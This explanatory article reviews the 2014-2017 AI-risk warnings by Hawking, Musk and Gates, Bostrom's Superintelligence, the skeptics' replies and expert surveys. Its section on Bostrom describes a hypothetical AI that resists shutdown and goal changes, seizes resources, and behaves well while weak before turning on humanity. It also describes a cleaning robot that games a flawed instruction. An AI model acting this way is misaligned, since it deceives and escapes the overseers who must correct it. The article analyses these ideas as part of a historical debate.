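# Celebrity warnings about AI from 2014 to 2017 and the skeptics' replies

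## What did the public warnings of 2014 to 2017 say?

Between 2014 and 2017, several people famous for work outside artificial intelligence (AI) research said publicly that AI could endanger humanity. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. They worried about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists, philosophers, journalists and think tanks replied, many of them as skeptics. Skeptics here are people who doubt that AI poses a danger of extinction, or that such a danger deserves attention now. Many skeptics think AI is extremely useful, and some build it for a living.

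The celebrities spoke in tweets, interviews and short articles. Several drew on *Superintelligence* (2014), a long and heavily qualified book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The differences between their remarks and the book matter for almost every reply, because a fair objection to a headline may not apply to Bostrom's argument.

### The warnings in order

Hawking's first prominent warning was a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), which the British daily The Independent published on 1 May 2014. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Transcendence* was a Hollywood film then in cinemas, and the four scientists feared that it would tempt people to dismiss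 intelligent machines as science fiction, which they wrote might be "our worst mistake in history". They wrote that creating AI would matter more than any earlier event in human history but could be the last such event "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They expected AI's short-term effects to depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could. They asked only for more research, since they found little serious work on the problem outside four non-profit institutes.

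The AI of the time made this hard to believe. The four authors cited as landmarks self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. In June 2014 a program had reportedly passed the Turing test, which City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking* (2014) described as fooling 30 percent of human judges into thinking it was a person. Each system did only one kind of task. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), one AI researcher told Erik Sofge that the field would be "baffled" if someone built a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future.

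Musk's warnings were shorter and more vivid. In June 2014 he told the business channel CNBC that he invested in AI partly to keep an eye on it, and that there had been movies about this, "like Terminator", as The Register (2014) reported. In early August he recommended Bostrom's book in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Pasick (2014) reproduced both tweets in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*.

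Musk made his most quoted remark on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at an MIT aeronautics conference. He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," Live Science (2014) quoted him as saying, and he added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. In the same answer, he said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international, "to make sure that we don't do something very foolish".

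Hawking's best-known sentence was also an answer to a question, this time about the software that helped him speak, which learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, he said that such primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In these remarks he did not soften the warning with a clause about learning to avoid the risks, as the May article had, and he made no request.

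Gates was the mildest of the three. On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz printed his whole answer in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and to be intelligent enough to worry about "a few decades after that". He said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned, but he proposed no measures. In the same session, he predicted that computers would be very good at vision, speech understanding and translation within ten years (Design News, 2015). He repeated his concern on Reddit in March 2016 (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). Musk took his own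 warning to a meeting of US governors in 2017.

Hawking, Musk and Gates were part of a loose network of people who read and quoted one another, and the press soon treated them as a bloc. A column in Scientific American oversimplified this by tracing all three warnings to Tegmark, who in 2014 co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Hawking had written with Tegmark, but Musk's August tweet was a book recommendation, and Gates was answering a stranger, though he did cite Musk.

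### The two open letters of 2015

Tegmark's institute did organize the two collective statements of the period. Readers often run them together, although they concern different problems.

The first dates from 11 January 2015 and followed a conference in Puerto Rico. The text, which the institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is calm and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Signing it therefore did not commit anyone to Musk's view of the danger. Hawking and Musk signed, and so did a large part of the AI establishment, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the neural networks behind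 most modern AI.

The stronger claims were in an attached paper, also called *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted. Most of its topics were near-term: jobs, liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and software that provably meets its specification. In one example, from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it follows this flawed instruction exactly by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. In the long-term section, they argued that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. They also quoted an expert panel of 2008–09 that had expressed "overall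 skepticism" about runaway self-improvement but still wanted more research.

Days later, on 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift for such research, which the institute would administer, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The second letter, of 28 July 2015, concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and feared an arms race that would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The danger they described did not require superintelligence, and the letter's text, in a copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), does not mention machines escaping control. The ban had broad support among researchers. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*,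 counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories at the launch, and the number later reached 2,981, with 17,190 other endorsers, including Hawking and Musk.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014, two months after the article in The Independent, so Hawking and his co-authors cannot have taken their case from the published version. The book and the article overlap because both draw on older ideas. By "superintelligence" Bostrom meant an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He started from a point he had made in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, so a machine with a comparable advantage over humans might come to dominate in turn.

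How could a machine get so far ahead? The mathematician Irving John Good had suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. This is the intelligence explosion: the hypothesis that an AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, compounding gains in ability. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a journal review of the book, gives Bostrom's way of putting it as a ratio:

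rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while human engineers do the work. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. If the effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, which makes the growth exponential. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. The dispute over the explosion is about which assumption is closer to the truth. Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise, and Brundage, who admired the book, thought it "hardly settles the issue".

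Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He defended it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper behind the corresponding chapter of the book. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom allowed that people might build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, but thought it probably easier to build one with a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi.

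Even a goal as harmless-sounding as that may lead to harm. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most goals give a capable agent reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off or altering it. Bostrom listed five things that are useful for nearly any purpose: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

The pi machine's only aim is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. More processors yield more digits, so it has reason to acquire processors, and the energy and raw material for them, without limit. It also has reason to prevent shutdown and to protect its goal from its makers, because the digits would stop if they turned it off or gave it a different task. Nobody programmed these subgoals. While the machine is weak, its best policy is to cooperate, because people supply the electricity and could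 cut it off. Its good behavior during that time is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later. Once it can expect more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, Bostrom wrote, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn".

Such an agent would harm people without malice, because they are in the way and because they and their surroundings are made of matter it can use. Capping its goal would not obviously prevent this. Bostrom considered an agent that is to make just 32 paperclips. It could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as checking had no relevant downside for it. He also noted that an agent may have no reason to expand without limit if it faces rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to gather resources easily.

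This leads to what Bostrom called the control problem. An outline of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) divides the remedies into limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. Bostrom distrusted the first because a superintelligence would probably get around the limits in ways its makers had not thought of. He also wrote in the book's preface that he suspected "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it.

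### From the argument to the headline

Together, these claims form a conditional argument. If an intelligence explosion happens, one system gains a commanding lead, and its makers have not solved the control problem, then catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The argument includes no date, and Bostrom wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in the same field, wrote more bluntly in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI *later* than AI scientists tended to. Human-level AI means AI that can do most human work at least as well as a typical person. The two wanted research to begin early because they thought that making such systems safe would take decades.

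Little of this reached people who learned about the subject from the news. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* (2014) described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising". City A.M. opened its report on Hawking's interview with the phrase "robot revolution", which does not appear in the remarks the BBC printed. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* turned Musk's wish to avoid doing something foolish into a wish to stop machines from "enslaving humanity".

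Musk and Hawking, as well as reporters, were responsible for simplifying the argument. Musk himself brought up the Terminator and the demon, and a demon has evil intentions. Hawking told the BBC what full AI "would" do, whereas Bostrom had argued about what it might do under stated conditions. The short versions described an enemy instead of a side effect and turned a conditional argument into something close to a forecast. But they kept the core claim that a machine much more capable than people could escape human control with fatal results.

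Skeptics often answered the short version of the argument. Brundage complained in 2015 that numerous op-eds tried to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of current AI, which Bostrom had never disputed. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, engaged more with Bostrom's book. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), he quoted Musk, Hawking and Gates, then presented Bostrom's paperclip-making machine as the leading example of how the apocalypse might unfold. He objected, among other things, that a computer which "wants" to turn the world into paperclips must have emotions. Bostrom had addressed that reading five years earlier, in a footnote on why he avoided the word "drive". He observed that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

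## Which of the skeptics' replies were new?

Few of them were. Skeptics had worked out most of their answers in two earlier disputes, and after 2014 they used them again.

The first dispute began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine Wired. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Joy was famous for work outside AI, so his essay was much like the celebrity warnings that came later. The other dispute was about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to much of what Joy feared. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 machines far smarter than people would transform human life, an event he called the singularity.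 Skeptics answered Joy and Kurzweil with many of the same arguments.

### What skeptics had said before 2014

The too-far-off argument is that dangerous AI is so distant that work on it now is wasted. Joy met a mild form of it within two weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid called worries about robots "premature". They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. But they did not call work on the danger a waste, and they thought all three of Joy's technologies deserved serious attention.

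Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more systematic case against Kurzweil's date in 2011. As summarized in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. There are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that each advance in understanding the brain reveals more complexity, that a copy would not work unless its makers knew how the parts behave, and that AI research did not seem to be speeding up. AI Impacts judged that they had given too little evidence to show that progress was too slow. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil wrote that Allen had borrowed the title of his book but apparently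 had not read it. Bostrom's defenders made a similar complaint about their critics three years later.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had already given a reason to expect delay that did not depend on brain science. Under Moore's law, the computing speed available at a given price doubles about every year and a half. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Lanier argued that software does not keep up, and joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from a robot uprising. Indexing the files on his laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but it ran overnight on his new and vastly faster one. Disk capacity had grown faster than connection speeds, and a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve. Faster chips alone would therefore not produce a machine able to write its own successor.

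In the same essay, Lanier made an early version of the hype argument, the reply that the alarm exaggerates what AI can do and serves myth, publicity or profit. He called AI "a belief system instead of a technology" and compared the expected arrival of all-powerful computers to religious prophecies of the end of the world. He also thought the belief was already doing harm, because people put up with bad software that they took to be clever, and Americans took on unnecessary debt to improve the credit ratings that crude programs gave them. This anticipated the present-harms argument, the reply that the harms AI already causes matter more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book. He allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought people still needed to deal with war, poverty, disease and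 climate change.

Brown and Duguid also made a political argument: they expected society to restrain dangerous technologies as it had restrained nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties then drastically slowed the industry. Brown and Duguid thought that Joy, like Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells before him, had left these forces out. But they also thanked him, because a warning can help to mobilize such forces and so prevent what it predicts. This is an awkward position for a skeptic, because if society responds to dangers partly because people warn of them, its record of coping is no reason to ignore the warnings.

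AI researchers gave their own collective answer in 2009, through a panel convened by the president of their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted the panel's "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement. According to the interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panelists also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "the overall comfort of scientists", and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel's nearer-term concerns included privacy, malicious software that learns, and legal liability.

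This is most of the expertise objection, which holds that the people warning about AI do not work in the field and that those who do are not worried. It was in print five years before Musk or Hawking publicly warned about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who both later became prominent skeptics.

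Popular culture played a part in this round too. Some panelists noted a "perception of urgency by non-experts", citing Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as an example. Bart Selman, one of the two chairs, later recalled in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings of the time had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. About five years on, he thought "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to technical progress, because machines were finally beginning to see and hear, and did not list celebrities among the reasons.

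### The Edge exchange of November 2014

Many people repeated these old arguments at the end of 2014, and in one case there is unusually direct evidence of why. On 14 November, John Brockman published a talk by Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, on Edge, a website he ran where scientists and writers debated ideas. Brockman explained in his introduction that Lanier had stopped by during Brockman's trip to San Francisco with "something on his mind", which was the news coverage of what Musk and Hawking had said about the dangers of AI. Brockman cited a CNBC story from June. Lanier then talked for an hour without interruption.

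Lanier's main claim, that AI had become a mythology resembling religion, was one he had made in 2000. He began his talk with the "latest round of anxiety", which he said Hawking and Musk had helped to stoke, because it was the one "resonating with people". He also introduced one of his economic arguments as a revival of something he had said before.

Brockman invited other contributors to reply in up to 500 words, and the page lists 18 of them. Four had also joined Edge's discussion of Lanier's manifesto fourteen years earlier: the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the historian George Dyson, the writer Kevin Kelly and the physicist Lee Smolin. Brockman called the subject "hardly new territory" and referred back to Joy. Not all 18 were skeptics, since they included Stuart Russell, who had written the article in The Independent with Hawking that May.

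The psychologist Steven Pinker raised one objection that had no real counterpart in the replies of Brown and Duguid, the AAAI panel or Allen. He asked why a superhumanly intelligent machine would want to take over at all, a question that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis had made hard to avoid. The earlier skeptics had disputed whether such machines would come, or when, or whether society could restrain them.

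Hawking's best-known sentence, from the BBC interview of 2 December, came too late for this exchange but led to the next one. Edge put a question to its contributors each year, and for 2015 it was "What Do You Think About Machines That Think?" In the prompt, Edge quoted Hawking's sentence and said it had "made international headlines". Nearly 200 people answered, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, and the essays filled a 541-page book. Brooks wrote in his that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded".

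Other replies, such as Shermer's and the 2015 article in Popular Science, also open with the famous names. These openings are weaker evidence than Brockman's account, because a columnist may mention a celebrity to attract readers to a piece he would have written anyway.

Some replies had other causes. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a blog post from late November, describes Lanier as one of several prominent thinkers who had recently challenged the way people talked about AI. Another was the philosopher John Searle, who had argued since the early 1980s that a computer can behave cleverly without understanding anything. Searle's article, published in The New York Review of Books in October, reviewed two books, one of them Bostrom's, so Bostrom's book was enough to prompt it.

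### Press coverage before and after the warnings

The best evidence on whether the warnings put AI in the news comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million New York Times articles published since January 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which of a list of specific hopes and fears it mentioned.

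The share of articles mentioning AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's first article. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel. Horvitz had convened that panel as the association's president to try to calm people down, and in doing so he may have helped start the wave of coverage. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

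Fear of losing control did grow, appearing in more than three times as large a share of AI articles by the end of the period as in the 1980s. A computer analysis of Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 found a similar rise. One article from 2015 mentions the worries of "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". But the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one worker in three had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that fear. The yearly totals, which come from one newspaper, show that AI was already getting much more attention when Musk and Hawking spoke up, but not how much of the rise was due to either man.

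### Bostrom's argument or the headline?

A reply may have been prompted by a celebrity's warning and have taken its content from an older essay, but neither fact makes it right or wrong. Its merit depends on whether it answers Bostrom's argument or only the headline version. Within days, MIRI assessed several of the Edge replies this way in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014).

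Smolin had written that people worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law". That is a fair criticism of some popular forecasts, but Bostrom's argument does not rest on Moore's law. Kelly did not see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible for outsiders to alter, but Bostrom's example of a machine built to calculate pi would be able to calculate more digits if no one could change its goal. Pinker came closer to answering Bostrom. As MIRI noted, he agreed with the orthogonality thesis, but he took the fear to be about power-hungry machines and did not address instrumental convergence.

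MIRI had a stake, since it had promoted the same argument for years. It also conceded that some participants might have been answering claims they had heard elsewhere, and that they probably had not had time to read the book. Replying to the headline can still be worthwhile, because far more people heard Musk's remark about summoning a demon than read Bostrom. A scientist who tells them that machines have no malice is correcting a real mistake, though not one that Bostrom made.

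Some replies passed the test even though a celebrity had helped to prompt them. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and Russell's co-author on the AI textbook, was answering the Edge question that quoted Hawking. But in the passage MIRI excerpted, he challenged Good's intelligence explosion and one of Bostrom's examples, a mind that works a thousand times faster than a person's. He doubted that such a mind could settle the conflicts of the Middle East, because more thinking does not solve every problem.

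### How many objections date from these years?

The fullest lists of objections come from an opponent of the skeptics, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists 35 objections in six categories. The largest category contains 13 technical objections, including the claims that superintelligence is impossible, that people could always switch it off, and that a machine without a body cannot hurt anyone. Other objections concern priorities, ethics ("Let the Smarter Beings Win") or the people involved, such as the claim that most AI researchers are not worried. Yampolskiy likened denying AI risk to denying climate change, so his list is a better guide to the range of objections than to their strength.

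He sorted them by type, not date, so the list gives no count for 2014 to 2017. A longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), cites a good deal from those years, including a 2015 interview in which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. But an objection cited from those years may have first been made earlier. Yampolskiy had built on earlier lists, including one by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who died in 1954. He also collected dismissive phrases that skeptics use. Two of them, "doom-and-gloom" and "Terminator-like fantasies", appear in Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy, fourteen years before Musk brought up the Terminator on CNBC.

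## Did AI researchers disagree with the celebrities?

Some AI researchers disagreed loudly with the celebrities, and others shared their concern. Judging by the surveys, the typical researcher thought a catastrophe unlikely but possible.

The expertise objection combines two claims. The first is that the people who warn about AI do not work in the field. This was true of Hawking, Musk and Gates, but not of Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in 2014. The second is that the people who do work in the field are not worried. That is a claim about thousands of people, and in 2015 writers usually supported it by quoting a handful of them.

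### Two lists of experts

Ramez Naam, a writer who had managed AI researchers for years, made the objection in 2015 in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the three celebrities he named had worked substantially with AI, and he quoted four people who had. Oren Etzioni complained that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy". Michael Littman took some near-term dangers seriously, such as trading programs that crash the economy, but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that most people who asked whether a superintelligent machine might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers. Andrew Ng said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience.

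Three of these four experts were rejecting the idea of a machine that wakes up, acquires free will or becomes conscious. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on any of these, since his pi-calculating machine causes harm by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. Naam's quotations are good evidence that leading researchers rejected the version of the warning in the headlines, but weaker evidence of what they thought about Bostrom's book. Etzioni and LeCun had also signed the research letter of January 2015.

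The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Naam that May in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recalled that when he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, people told him instead that no real expert believed in it. The celebrities' fame plausibly made the worry harder to dismiss as a fringe belief, so critics pointed to their lack of AI credentials. But this account relies on one participant's memory, and the AAAI panel had already contrasted calm scientists with alarmed outsiders in 2009.

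Alexander then listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He included only prestigious professors and industry scientists who had made several strong statements about an early singularity or extreme risk. One was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and the risks to become practically important after that. Another was Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. He had warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester, who called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario", had chaired the group on long-term control within the largely skeptical AAAI panel.

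One weakness of Alexander's list is that it could include researchers who expected superintelligence without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that machines would surpass people by 2050 and, unlike Musk, welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Alexander also looked specifically for researchers who took the idea seriously, so his list cannot show how common they were, and Naam's four quotations have the same limit as evidence about the skeptics. So do much longer lists. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. That is far too many people to call a fringe, but the number of signatures does not show what share of their colleagues agreed.

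Alexander himself thought that competing lists exaggerated the disagreement. He quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was improbable and remote, people should think about it and prepare precautions. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some work. By Alexander's account, skeptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted a panic or a ban on research. This describes LeCun and Horvitz well but Musk less well, since he was already inclined to want regulatory oversight. Alexander conceded that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act".

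### What can expertise settle?

The expertise objection is about how far to trust a speaker. Most people who read Hawking's remarks to the BBC could not judge whether full AI would "take off on its own", and his work on black holes gave them little reason to take his word for it. Anyone relying only on a celebrity's authority should have wanted to know what AI researchers thought.

However, Bostrom's argument does not rest on anyone's authority. If the orthogonality thesis is false, it is false whether Musk or Russell defends it, and a critic has to show where it fails. Knowing who believes a claim is most useful to people who cannot examine the reasons for it.

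AI researchers are also experts on only some parts of the argument. They know better than Hawking did what current systems can do and which problems have proved hard. But building image classifiers may not teach them what a far more capable agent would do, or how governments and companies would respond to it. A reader of Alexander's essay argued that people who expect great things of AI are more likely to enter the field, so researchers' belief in it may reflect self-selection. Alexander replied that someone might distrust worried researchers as biased, or worried outsiders as ignorant, but that a critic who did both had "ruled out ever trusting anyone".

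### A survey from before the warnings

Computer scientists had long been divided on this question. The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues around 1972. Among those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

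In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported Michie's result and a new survey of their own. They sent it out between November 2012 and May 2013, a year or more before Hawking's first article, so the celebrities cannot have influenced the answers. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of human-level AI. They then asked respondents to suppose it existed and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

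| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

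The 8 percent in the last column is the average chance that the 29 people in the most-cited group gave to a catastrophe if human-level AI arrives. It is not the share of them who expected one.

Müller and Bostrom summarized their results as about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. But about two thirds of the replies came from conferences that one or both of them had organized or hosted, where many participants already took general AI seriously or had a philosophical interest in it. Among the most-cited authors, the combined figure for bad and extremely bad outcomes was 21 percent.

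People who thought the subject foolish may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, wrote back that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this problem, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got answers from three. None of the three expected human-level AI later than their group's average, but both men acknowledged that the sample was too small to settle the matter.

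### Etzioni's single question

Etzioni did not trust these numbers, so he collected his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honor for people with long and significant records in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it consisted of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence followed by one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 percent:

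| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In some ways this survey was better than Bostrom's. It sampled distinguished researchers who were not chosen for an interest in general AI, and a larger share of them replied than of the most-cited authors in Bostrom's. It is good evidence that eminent researchers did not expect superintelligence soon.

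On 20 September 2016, Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He noted that 92.5 percent of the Fellows had answered "more than 25 years" or "never", and he called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that few of them considered AI a threat, although he had not asked them about threats.

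Russell was one of the 80 respondents to Etzioni's survey. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was counted among the experts who saw no danger. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that people can believe a danger is decades away and still consider it a danger, as many do with climate change. Bostrom thought the dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early. His results and Etzioni's were also compatible. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50 percent, so it was no surprise that most of Etzioni's thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away.

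Dafoe and Russell also argued that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked leading researchers about the threat. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied had given at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's conclusion did not follow from his data, but this figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 29 people had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. The figure also combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, which might include mass unemployment.

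MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, below the critique. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He still maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data and that his article had offered "unique data". He also agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He neither defended nor withdrew the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", writing only that the two sides differed on many details and that "time will tell".

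Etzioni took a more defensible position in an article in Inverse, an online magazine. He granted that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but denied that it was urgent. His survey supports that view, at least on timing, but arguing that a threat is too far off to be urgent is different from finding that experts see no threat.

### How the wording changes the answer

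While arguing with Etzioni, Dafoe also helped run a larger survey led by Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts. They invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and about a fifth replied, 352 in all. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the results for many questions that the team deliberately worded in more than one way.

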